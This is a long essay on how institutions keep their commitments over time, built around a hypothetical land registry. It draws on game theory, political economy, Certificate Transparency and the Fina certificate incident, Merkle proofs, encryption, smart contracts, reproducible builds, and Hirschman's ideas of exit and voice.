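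The registry needs a tenth keeper to withstand three dishonest ones. If three of the nine keepers may fail to turn up, the registry can require only six signatures, or its work will stop. But three dishonest keepers could then sign one version of an entry with three honest colleagues and a contradictory version with the other three, giving both versions six signatures. With ten keepers, the registry could require seven signatures and still work when three stay away. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members. At most three of those four are dishonest, so at least one honest keeper would have to sign both versions, which she would refuse to do.

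The limit is the same whether bribery, conviction or a broken machine makes a member faulty. In that respect it suits an institution whose future keepers nobody can predict. But more than two-thirds of the members still have to follow the procedure, and the mathematics doesn't give them a reason to. It also assumes a value for f, so the founders have to estimate how many keepers might become faulty at once.

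### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Deterrence depends on someone punishing a breach. When the offender is a ruler, the punishers are often ordinary people, who are weak unless they act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, which it is when they expect citizens to unite against a breach. Uniting is hard because a breach rarely affects all citizens in the same way.

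Suppose the head keeper can seize land from the hill farmers or the valley farmers, and loses his post only if both groups resist. Each group's land is worth 8, and a group loses 1 by resisting. He takes land worth 3 from the hill farmers. They have 5 left if they accept this and 4 if they resist alone. If the valley farmers join them, they recover the land and end up with 7. But the valley farmers have 7 if they help and 8 if they don't, so they don't help.

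The other group has a reason to help the hill farmers only if it thinks it will be next and expects them to help in return. Then giving up 1 now is better than losing 3 next year. If the head keeper knows that both groups reason this way, he takes nothing, and each group keeps its 8 without having to resist.

The two groups need not like each other or believe in property as a principle, but they must agree on what counts as a seizure. Suppose the head keeper moves a boundary in the register, and the hill farmers call it theft while the valley farmers call it a correction. The valley farmers see no breach, so they stay at home, and the head keeper loses nothing. He may also encourage the disagreement, perhaps by giving the valley farmers some of the land.

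Writing a rule down can help even if the document has no force of its own, because everyone can then watch for the same breach. Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and 1689, when Parliament's leaders replaced James II and listed in a Declaration of Rights what a monarch must not do. A clear written rule works best for commitments such as "no past entry is altered", where a breach is easy to recognise, and less well against slow reinterpretation, where at least half of the audience sees each step as a correction.

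### Who guards the guardians?

Everyone who detects, judges or punishes a breach is another maintainer, and may not care about the commitment either. The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), which looks for a position between two older views. The Roman poet Juvenal mocked husbands who set guards over their wives, since nobody was guarding the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

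Hurwicz starts by distinguishing the legal game, which includes only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which includes everything people can actually do. Economists sometimes call an equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody gains by changing only their own move. Hurwicz objects that this holds only among legal moves. Myerson gives the example of chess, where either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king. The rules of chess do not prevent this, but players refrain because it would damage their reputation outside the game.

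The figure of 0.3% for the registry covers only the legal game, in which a keeper can either sign an alteration or refuse. In the true game she can also forge a colleague's signature, threaten the auditor or burn the volumes, so somebody has to make the keepers follow the rules.

If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought experience was less discouraging, since people enforce many rules reasonably well, and he described several ways the chain can stop. One is physical enforcement, such as car park spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat.

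Hurwicz gave more weight to people he called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to make others behave. He thought such people existed but were rare, and mentioned judges who honestly apply what they believe the constitution means. Intervenors share the values that the rules protect, so Hurwicz's own solution brings back shared values for a few well-placed people, although he argued that enforcement can also succeed without them.

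Voters can take the intervenors' place. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors protect them, citizens can vote the supervisors out, and their replacements have a selfish reason to do better. Ambition may also lead officials to act against corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who had not been elected, set up a sting operation and had the culprits arrested. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe they acted out of self-interest, since the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. But such a case advances a career only if the public or a superior rewards it, so the officials' self-interest depended on other people's disapproval of bribery.

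Guards can also watch one another in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Three guards are then enough, but only if, as Hurwicz says, being watched makes people honest. The circle itself does not stop the three from sharing the treasure among themselves. Hurwicz accepts that some rules cannot work in some societies because of what people there want, and gives Prohibition in the United States as a likely example.

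### Officials who trust their paymaster

Myerson, who shared the Nobel prize with Hurwicz, argues that only the prospect of large future rewards will keep senior officials honest, because their temptations are large and their abuses are hard to detect. But whoever promises the rewards may be tempted not to pay. For example, a leader who holds money that officials have deposited as bonds can convict an innocent official, keep the money and sell the post again.

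He develops this with a model of a provincial governor. Suppose she can secretly take 30,000 a year. Costly crises strike her province about once in ten years if she governs honestly and four times in ten years if she doesn't. The leader can see the crises but not the theft. Corruption adds 0.3 crises a year, so each crisis must cost her 100,000 in promised rewards to offset what she steals. If she could also gain 500,000 by open rebellion, her promised rewards must never fall below that sum, so the leader must owe her at least 600,000 before any crisis. If she wouldn't trust the leader to pay that much, no scheme of rewards can keep her both honest and loyal.

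If a crisis strikes when the leader owes her exactly 600,000, the cheapest workable scheme is a trial that gives her a five-in-six chance of keeping her post and the full 600,000, and a one-in-six chance of dismissal with nothing. That gamble is worth 500,000 to her. But a successor will pay the leader for the post, so he profits from dismissing her and has a strong incentive to rig the trial. Myerson therefore argues that other high officials must witness it. If they saw the leader cheat her, they would stop believing his promises to them and would begin to steal or rebel themselves.

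Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, finds the same logic in the origins of government. A ruler needs captains to defeat his challengers and has to promise them a share of his income. If he deals with each captain separately, he can cheat one without the others finding out. Captains foresee this, so he can recruit only a limited number. If they meet regularly at court, cheating one can lose him the support of all. Giving his supporters the means to bring him down therefore lets him recruit a stronger force.

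This chain of guards ends because the leader watches the officials and the officials, as a group, watch the leader. But it protects the leader's promises to his supporters at court, and the farmers are not among them. Myerson himself says that the essential agreement in his model is between the leader and the people who help him win power, not the general population. A court of well-paid keepers would defend their salaries, but it would defend the old entries only if the salaries depended on them, for instance because the fees that paid the keepers would stop once landowners heard of a forgery.

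Another drawback of the arrangement is that the cheapest way to reward officials is to keep deferring payment, which makes the longest-serving officials very expensive to remove. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, finds that in the long run they can become an entrenched aristocracy.

### What people expect of one another

Myerson concedes that rewards alone cannot explain why officials enforce one constitution instead of another. Anybody could write a different constitution and start acting on it. Officials would punish this as treason, but he writes that what counts as treason rests on "an arbitrary social consensus". He therefore proposes a modest test, which is that rules are enforceable if each person's best move is a legal one when they expect everyone else to act legally. Many sets of rules could pass that test in the same society, and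 he thinks culture and tradition settle which one people follow.

The economist Kaushik Basu builds a theory of law on such expectations. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, he points out that a law is only words on paper and asks why a new speed limit should change how anybody drives. The threat of fines, the usual explanation, does not settle the question, because the police could already fine drivers or leave them alone before the law was written, and they are as free as the drivers to ignore it afterwards. ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper* describes well-drafted laws that citizens, police and magistrates all disregard.

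In lecture slides, Basu adds the enforcer to the game as a third player. In a registry version of the game, two clerks each choose whether to keep accurate records or falsify them, and an inspector chooses whether to check their work or look away. The payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's last.

| What the clerks do | Inspector looks away | Inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep accurate records | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
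| Only the second falsifies | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Only the first falsifies | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both falsify | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If all three expect honest records and regular checks, nobody gains by changing alone. A clerk who falsified records would get 6 instead of 7, and an inspector who stopped checking would get 0 instead of 1. The same holds if all three expect falsified records and no checks. A clerk who turned honest would get 1 instead of 2, as would an inspector who began to check. The same people with the same wants can therefore sustain either pattern. On Basu's account, a new law works when it moves everyone's expectations from one pattern to the other at the same time.

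The registry's keepers would then need much less in common than Hope and Ludlow demand. They would have to agree on what counts as altering an entry and expect one another to react when someone does it, but they would not have to value unaltered entries. These expectations may also pass to newcomers more easily than convictions do, since a new clerk can see for herself whether the inspector checks.

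Values still limit which expectations can last. Suppose a new inspector dislikes the accuracy rule so much that looking away is worth 2 to her even when both clerks are honest. She then prefers to look away whatever the clerks do. The clerks soon learn this and both falsify, so the honest pattern is no longer possible, even though the rules have not changed. Under the enforcement theories, then, shared expectations can replace shared values only while maintainers' wants stay within a certain range. That range includes indifferent and moderately greedy maintainers, but it may not include one who opposes the commitment on principle, especially if she is the inspector.

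Expectations can also collapse faster than convictions, because each person's expectations depend on everyone else's. One well-publicised forgery that goes unpunished might persuade all nine keepers that the others have stopped caring. Self-interest then does little to repair the damage. In Basu's game, an inspector who starts checking falsified records immediately loses 1. If the clerks respond by becoming honest, each clerk gains 5, but the inspector is still worse off than when she looked away. Unless somebody else rewards her, she will start checking only if she cares about the records or the people who rely on them.

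## The view that software can hold maintainers to a commitment

An inspector who stops caring does harm only because the registry relies on her. Many people who build blockchains and security software want to end that reliance. They would protect the farmer's records by making any alteration technically impossible, ruinously expensive or certain to show, regardless of what the keepers value or expect of one another.

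### Hardness

Stark (2023), in *Atoms, Institutions, Blockchains*, offers a general theory of this ambition. Stark works for the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, and uses "hardness" to mean a system's capacity to make a statement about the future very likely to be true. Stark calls such a statement a "cast", such as "this entry will read the same in thirty years as it does today".

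One can measure hardness as the probability that the cast comes true, or as the price of making it false. If Alice owes Bob 100 dollars under a contract, the probability is Bob's chance of winning in court, which his lawyer can estimate. The price is what Alice would have to spend on better lawyers, or on fleeing the country, to avoid paying. Estimating either figure takes more than the words of the contract, because it also depends on facts such as whether Bob can afford to sue and whether the judge takes bribes.

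The two measures can differ. Suppose an alteration at the registry takes six signatures, and each keeper would sell hers for 20,000 dollars. Bribing all six then costs 120,000 dollars, which is enough to protect a field worth 50,000 dollars but not one worth far more because it has oil under it. The cost of bribery also offers no protection against keepers who would alter the entry out of conviction.

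According to Stark, people have drawn hardness from physical things, from institutions and, recently, from blockchains. A wall works without anyone to enforce it, and nobody can bribe it. But nature provides a limited range of such barriers, and technology weakens them. In the early 1800s, news crossed North America at about the speed of a pigeon, so election results from the east coast could not influence voters in the west. Once news travelled faster, Canada had to pass laws against early reporting, and American media organisations adopted a convention against it. Institutions can make almost any promise that people are willing to enforce. But most institutions work only within national borders, the state can undermine many of them, and outsiders find it hard to tell how reliable they are.

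Stark argues that blockchains can make promises nearly as detailed as an institution's without depending on any particular institution. People still have to maintain the software, but anyone can do so, anonymously and from anywhere. This partly answers Hope and Ludlow, who stress that people are part of every technology. The farmer needs some people to maintain the ledger, but others can replace the current maintainers if they quit or turn against her. Stark accepts that a blockchain loses this advantage when it comes to depend on a specific group, because it is then "just another institution". The theory also doesn't imply that hard things should never change. An apartment building has to stand for decades, but its owners may still be right to demolish it one day.

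### Rules that anyone can check

To take over a system from its founders, strangers need to see that its rules are fair. *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020) calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not favour or target anyone in particular. A rule that gives 2 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) to anyone who mines a block meets this standard, but a rule that gives Bob 1000 coins does not, even if Bob is an excellent programmer who deserves them.

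Buterin gives four rules for designers: leave specific people and outcomes out of the mechanism, let the public see the code and verify that it runs correctly, keep it simple, and seldom change it. Simplicity matters because a mechanism with fifty interacting settings probably has some combination that benefits the designer's friends, which is much less likely with only two. Frequent changes also make favoritism easier, because keepers who revise the fees every spring know exactly whom each revision will help, while founders cannot predict who will own which plot in thirty years.

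People also have to see that everyone else can see the fairness, or they will worry that the others are about to leave. Credible neutrality therefore supports the shared expectation that Basu's theory of law relies on. It also lets people with different values run the same mechanism, since none of them has to endorse a judgement about Bob. But Buterin admits that neutrality is never complete, because mining rewards favour people with cheap electricity. He also admits that a perfectly neutral mechanism can still be terrible. For example, a registry that accepted every claim in order of arrival would treat everyone alike but be useless as evidence of ownership.

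In a New Year's Day post that Fortune (2026) quotes, Buterin said applications should pass the "walkaway test", meaning "they keep running even if the original developers disappear". Later that month, he applied the test to Ethereum. The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers* reports his comparison with a hammer, which belongs to the buyer and works whatever happens to the shop. He wanted Ethereum to be able to "ossify if we want to", meaning its core rules could stay the same for years. He said this would take several more years of work, including new cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has since made passing the test its ultimate goal.

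The test works well for a system whose developers retire or go bankrupt. It is less demanding than the farmer's question, because keepers who lose interest in a commitment usually stay in their jobs. A program might work for decades after its developers died, but fail within a week if they stayed and used their power to update it. The farmer needs to know what the keepers could do if they stayed and wanted the commitment gone, and that depends on the device that protects it.

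### Records: hash chains and Merkle trees

Programmers protect records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

The registry could use such a function to build a hash chain, in which each new entry contains the hash of the one before. If a keeper alters entry 4, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 5. She can update that copy, but doing so changes the hash of entry 5, so she also has to update entry 6 and every later entry. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash beforehand can then see that it has changed. Blockchains link their blocks of entries in this way.

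Checking a long chain is slow because a farmer who wants to connect entry 4 with the latest hash needs all the entries in between. A Merkle tree reduces the work by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers every entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a technical specification, gives an example with seven entries. In the version below, each hash is labelled with the numbers of the entries it covers.

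```
                   root
                 /      \
            h1234        h567
           /     \      /    \
        h12      h34   h56    h7
        / \      / \   / \     |
      h1   h2  h3  h4 h5  h6   |
      |    |   |   |  |   |    |
      1    2   3   4  5   6    7
```

Suppose the farmer's title is entry 4 and she already has the root. The registry can prove that her entry is in the tree by sending her h3, h12 and h567. This is an inclusion proof, and she checks it as follows.

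1. She hashes her own copy of the title to get h4.
2. She hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. She hashes h12 and h34 together to get h1234.
4. She hashes h1234 and h567 together and compares the result with the root.

If her copy differs from the registry's entry by one letter, the results will not match. She needs only three hashes because each one stands for a whole branch of the tree. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a registry with a billion entries could be about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

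A consistency proof shows that the registry has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the farmer saved the root, h1234, when there were four entries. The registry now sends her h567, and she hashes the two together. If the result is today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. If a keeper has altered entry 2, today's tree has a different hash in place of h1234, and the keepers have no practical way to find a false h567 that would combine with her h1234 to give today's root. If she had saved the root at three entries, she would need h3, h4, h12 and h567. She would rebuild the old root from h12 and h3, and today's root from all four hashes. For a billion entries, Laurie and colleagues put the maximum length of a proof at 31 hashes.

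Both proofs depend on a root that the keepers cannot replace. If the only copy is on the registry's website, they can rewrite every entry and replace the old root with a new one. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* therefore advises operators to share their roots widely and users to keep old ones. The registry might print its root in the local newspaper each week, so that a forger would also have to alter the back issues held in every library.

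A blockchain adds another obstacle, because an operator who alters an old entry damages only her own copy. The other operators' software rejects any block that does not fit the chain. She could change the shared ledger only if enough of them agreed, as Ethereum's operators did in 2016. The hashes also preserve any false titles entered in the ledger.

### Openness: Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees already help to keep records of website certificates open. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Certification authorities issue these certificates. Any authority that a browser trusts can vouch for any website, so a single careless or corrupt one can help a thief impersonate the bank. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds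 of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes this as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency.

Certificate Transparency is a system of transparency logs, public lists designed so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. It works in five steps.

1. An authority sends each planned certificate to several logs.
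2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period, normally a day.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough timestamps, usually two.
5. Organisations called monitors download the new entries, check that each log has only grown, and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request.

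The authorities did not have to believe in openness for this to work. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, points out that logging gave them extra work and did nothing to attract customers. Google planned for its Chrome browser to eventually reject unlogged certificates. According to MDN's reference page *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome now requires logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Firefox has a similar rule on desktop computers from version 135. An authority that cares only about sales therefore logs its certificates, because few customers would buy one that browsers reject. Software makes the rule easy to enforce, but Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, chose to enforce it.

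The operator of a log can still cheat by showing different lists to different people. Suppose the registry shows the farmer a tree that contains her title, and shows a buyer another tree in which the same land belongs to the head keeper's cousin. Each tree has its own root, and each person's inclusion proof is valid. The farmer and the buyer can discover the fraud only by comparing roots. If the registry signed both roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that it lied.

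The original designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to compare roots with one another, which they called gossip. As Educated Guesswork explains, browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other, and no browser seems to have adopted the idea. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) confirms that gossip remains undeployed. It counts six log operators and 13 organisations that run monitors, so the system depends on a fairly small group to keep it honest.

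A browser also accepts a log's promise to publish a certificate without waiting for proof of publication. A dishonest authority could therefore issue a false certificate in secret if two logs gave it timestamps and never published the entry. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) reports that Chrome checks a small sample of timestamps against Google's own records, and that its engineers aim to respond to problems with logs within 24 hours. Educated Guesswork objects that this makes Google the guarantor, so users have to trust Google instead of the logs.

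Kong and colleagues propose instead that the monitors compare what every log has shown them and jointly sign the result. A user can then rely on any one monitor for the agreed list. Their prototype runs with 32 monitors and still works if eight of them behave arbitrarily. It tolerates any number of corrupt authorities and log operators, provided that at least one log still works. But it assumes that a majority of monitors are honest, so it shifts the need for reliable people to the monitors, where there are more of them.

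### Privacy: withholding the key

Publishing a root does not protect the registry's private letters. A log could show that someone had opened them, but only after the farmer's secret was out, so she needs a device that prevents anyone from reading them in the first place.

Stark observes that privacy used to depend on physical limits. In the 1950s, the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover could not spy on every American because it did not have enough agents. Surveillance has since become much easier, so privacy now depends mostly on the restraint of the institutions that carry people's messages. End-to-end encryption makes those messages hard to read again. The sender's device scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it, so the operator carrying the message cannot read it.

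The sender and recipient can agree on a key even if the operator sees everything they send. In one common method, they start with two public numbers, say 5 and 23. The farmer secretly picks 3, raises 5 to that power to get 125, and divides by 23. She sends the remainder, 10. Her lawyer secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 17. The farmer then raises 17 to the power of 3 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 14. The lawyer raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and is also left with 14. The operator has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17, but not the 14 that serves as their key. With such small numbers, he could find it by trial and error. Real systems use much larger numbers, or a similar calculation on curves, so that no known method could find the key in a useful time.

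An operator who becomes curious therefore cannot read messages already sent, and neither can a court that orders him to hand them over. He can still see who writes to whom and when, and can shut the service down.

He may also be able to cheat on future messages. People usually get each other's public numbers from the operator. He could give the farmer a number of his own and pretend to be the lawyer, then do the same to the lawyer, and read everything as it passed through. The two can catch him by comparing numbers in person. Transparency.dev describes another remedy, a directory of these numbers, or keys, that uses a transparency log. The operator could still substitute a key, but doing so would leave public evidence.

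The registry's promise raises a further difficulty because the letters are between a landowner and the registry itself. Encryption can keep out the postal service, the company that hosts the registry's computers and any keeper without a key. But the keepers who answer the letters have to read them, and encryption can't stop them from telling other people what the letters say.

### Promised behaviour: contracts and builds

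Smart contracts let an institution commit itself to an action as well as to a record. Suppose a buyer pays $10,000 into a contract on a blockchain. The program pays the seller once six keepers have signed the land transfer, and refunds the buyer if they have not signed within 60 days. Keepers who dislike the buyer can refuse to sign, but they cannot take the money or stop the refund.

That is true only if nobody holds an administrator key, a password-like secret that gives its owner powers over the contract. Developers cannot edit a contract once it is on Ethereum's ledger, but many publish one contract that forwards every request to a second one, and keep a key that can change where the requests go. Whoever holds the key can replace the refund rule overnight, while the address the buyer uses stays the same. Someone checking the contract has to look for forwarding, for commands that only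 the owner can give, and for any other contract it relies on, since that may have an administrator too.

Giving up the key also means giving up the power to fix mistakes. Stark warns that small mistakes in a program can have severe results when no official has the discretion to correct them. If an error in the code sets the wait for a refund at 60 years, the buyer has to wait 60 years. Some developers compromise by delaying every change, perhaps for 30 days, so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money first. Others divide the key, so that a change needs five signatures out of nine. The commitment then depends again on how many of the keepers are bad, and there is still the danger that they all change their minds together.

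Users also have to know that the program they run was built from the source code that reviewers read. A messaging company could publish clean source code and send out an app that secretly copies each message before encrypting it. Reproducible builds address this. The developers remove anything that makes the finished program vary between builds, such as the compilation date, and publish exact instructions. Anyone who follows the instructions should get a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the official one. Volunteers compile the program themselves and compare the hash of their file with the hash of the official one. A mismatch means that the official program did not come from the published source, or that someone made a mistake in the build.

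Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler would pass this check if every volunteer used it, because they would all produce the same corrupt file. To test the official compiler, they can build its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source code again. If the official compiler has not been tampered with, this last file should be identical to it. A forger would have to plant matching tricks in both compilers to escape detection. Somebody still has to read the source code, which may contain a visible back door that nobody has noticed.

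An operator could also send a doctored version to one person and the genuine one to everyone else. Logs can help here too. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* mentions that developers now use them for finished programs as well as certificates. If a phone accepts only updates whose hashes appear in a public log, the operator cannot target the farmer without leaving a trace that others can find.

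### Someone has to look

These devices differ in how much they depend on people once a maintainer turns against the commitment. Encryption and a contract without an administrator key prevent certain breaches, while Merkle trees, transparency logs and reproducible builds mostly reveal them. Revealing a breach helps only if someone is looking, recognises it as a breach and has the power to act on it.

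The prospect of being found out can still deter a breach. For the keeper with 180,000 dollars of future pay at stake, a public log that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 90% would raise the largest bribe she would refuse from 18,000 dollars to 162,000. But this assumes her superiors dismiss her when they find out. If they do nothing, the limit falls to zero, however good the log is.

A case from 2025 shows how long a breach can remain publicly visible. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Someone who had one of these certificates and its secret key, and who could intercept users' traffic, could have impersonated the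 service to users who trusted Fina. Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal tests and had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify that Fina had destroyed the keys, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, so anyone could have found the first one in February 2024. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find it because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about suspicious certificates. But the monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also received too many notices to review by hand, had not filtered them well enough, and had not switched on alerts for all its own domains.

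Outsiders noticed before Cloudflare did. On 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued, someone posted about a possible problem on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its official channel for security flaws, but staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang posted *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) to a public mailing list that Mozilla hosts. It listed three certificates that were still valid, and a Cloudflare team saw it and began to investigate.

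Cloudflare could not revoke the certificates itself, so it notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 UTC that day. Microsoft said about nine hours later that it was blocking them, and Fina had revoked the last one by 06:34 the next morning. The fix took less than a day once people with the power to act were paying attention.

A user's risk had depended on decisions by the makers of browsers and operating systems. Cloudflare found that Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, while those of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Ben Wilson of Mozilla confirmed in a reply to Zhang that Firefox had never trusted Fina. Other readers of the mailing list quickly found more faulty certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle. The public logs had let strangers check one another's work, as the logs' designers wanted, but for a year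 and a half those strangers either had not looked or had not spoken up.

Luck also played a part. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 for encrypted look-ups do not. If Fina's staff had left these certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them, and the certificates might not have been discovered. Fina's explanation even mentioned their publication as a consequence of the error, and Cloudflare replied that publishing them was not a mistake.

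Hiring a monitor does not remove the need for care either. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied five monitoring services and the contents of 88 logs, and they warn that a fraudulent certificate may escape detection if a monitor gives its customers an incomplete list. A company that uses such a service relies on another maintainer, and it will seldom have a reason to question that maintainer's diligence until something goes wrong.

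The table sets out how far each device limits the people who run it.

| Device | What it binds | Whom it binds | What stays at maintainers' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Past entries: a change shows against any saved root | Record keepers, as long as outsiders hold old roots | Whether new entries are true, and whether anyone acts on a mismatch |
| Certificate Transparency | Publication of certificates: browsers reject those without timestamps, and monitors can spot false ones | Certification authorities and, less firmly, log operators | Which authorities and logs to trust, whether programs other than browsers require logging, and whether to revoke a false certificate |
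| End-to-end encryption | The content of messages: those without the key cannot read it | The operator and anyone else who carries the messages | What recipients disclose, who receives which keys, what the next update contains, and whether the service continues |
| Smart contract without an administrator key | Actions written into the program: nobody has a special power to stop or redirect them | The contract's authors and users | What facts people report to it, and whether the blockchain's operators keep the same rules |
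| Reproducible build | The match between published source code and the finished program: a difference shows when others rebuild it | Developers and distributors | What the source code does, whether anyone rebuilds it, and what changes come next |

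## The view that the right to leave is the best protection

A farmer who catches the keepers altering an entry still has to persuade somebody to correct it. Advocates of the right to leave would rather let her take her records and go. If she can do that easily, the keepers' values matter much less, and keepers who depend on her fees have a selfish reason not to drive her away.

### Leaving and complaining

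The economist Albert Hirschman set the terms of this debate in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and complain when they could easily leave.

Later theorists have made exit the more basic of the two. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) describes a formal model by the political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder, in which a government gives way to a citizen only if it needs her more than it needs what it is trying to take, and if leaving would be better for her than putting up with the loss. Suppose the registry tries to charge a landowner an extra 30 a year and would lose 100 a year if she left. If moving her records costs her the equivalent of 20 a year, the keepers drop the charge.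 If it costs her 40, she pays, and they can ignore her complaints.

In this model, exit mainly protects people who can move. The model's example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could move its money abroad more easily than Swedish workers could move their jobs. At the registry, a company with land in ten districts might get its charge cancelled while the farmer next door kept paying.

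Hirschman himself worried that the first people to leave would be those most likely to press for improvement. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his explanation of why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. The commercial shippers, who would have complained loudest, switched to trucks. Because the state subsidised the railways, the managers did not much mind the lost revenue, and nobody was left to shame them into improving. Hirschman thought that state schools might suffer in the same way when the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones. In an extract from the book, Hirschman (1994) wrote that such departures left voice "fatally weakened".

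The right to leave can undermine a commitment when its supporters are the ones who leave. Suppose 1,000 landowners elect the keepers of a land registry, and 550 of them favour open records. If 150 of those 550 get fed up and move to a rival registry, the remaining supporters are outvoted 450 to 400. The 150 who left have protected themselves, but everyone who stayed loses the commitment to open records.

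Schoppa argues that people also gain power when they have no way out. If nobody can escape a bad decision, each person has more reason to join a protest and to expect that others will. Schoppa takes one example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond when exit is easy or nearly impossible, and to respond worst in between, when only the most active people can leave. The argument is theoretical, and it works best where rulers need the support of the people they govern. If it is right, making it slightly easier to leave a closed institution could do harm.

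### What a leaver can take along

Hope and Ludlow rely on the right to leave more than most writers do, because they want people to be able to choose among many blockchain communities, but they spend much of a chapter on what can go wrong. A community might pay pensions only to those who stay, issue a currency that members may keep when they leave but nobody outside will accept, or lock members' savings into a smart contract for years. It would find it very hard to stop a member from taking bitcoin that she holds with her own key. She probably could not take a voting token tied to her fingerprint, although a rival community might treat it as evidence of good citizenship and reward her with tokens of its own.

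Hope and Ludlow think members need the right to leave even if they can read the contract before they join, because some people are born into a community, others join under pressure, and communities sometimes rewrite or ignore their own rules. They also think that people who pick the wrong community should not be stuck in it for life.

Relationships are among the hardest things to take along when leaving a community. Hope and Ludlow imagine young members of the Lakota nation who have built their friendships and businesses in a blockchain community devoted to Lakota culture. They come to think its policies are unethical, but the majority always outvotes them. They are free to start a second Lakota community, but it would be of little use to them unless enough other people came too.

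A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose a messaging service is worth 100 to a user, of which 80 comes from the contacts she can reach there and 20 from everything else. A rival offers the same 20 plus better privacy, which she values at 40, but from the rival she can reach only a share *s* of her contacts. The rival is then worth

20 + 80*s* + 40

to her, which reaches 100 when *s* is 0.5. Unless she can reach at least half her contacts from the rival, she does better to stay. If she can reach none of them, leaving would cut the value she gets from 100 to 60. Her formal right to leave is then worth nothing to her, even though she and all her contacts would each get 140 if they moved together. Any trouble involved in moving makes this worse. If switching costs her the equivalent of 8, she needs to be able to reach 60% of her contacts.

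The same calculation shows why departures may stop early. Suppose a tenth of the users value privacy at 90 and everyone else values it at 40. The tenth will leave, because the rival is worth 110 to them even if they can reach nobody there. But if they are spread evenly among everyone's contacts, the other users would get only 68 (20 + 8 + 40) by following them, so they stay. As with Hirschman's railways, the service has lost the users most likely to have fought for privacy.

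There are two main ways round this. A large group can agree to move on the same day, which is difficult to organise. Or designers can let users of the two services reach one another, so that *s* is close to 1 from the start and even the first person to leave gets 140.

### A legal right to fork

Contacts matter less for software that people run on their own machines, and here the law has protected the right to leave for decades. Copyleft uses copyright to keep a program free to copy. Its best-known form is the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which the programmer Richard Stallman first published in 1989. The GPL lets anyone run, study, change and share a program. Anyone who distributes a version of the program must make its source code available under the same licence. Under version 3 of the GPL, these rights are irrevocable as long as the user keeps to the conditions. If the maintainers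 turn against them, users can fork the program and carry on from the last version they liked.

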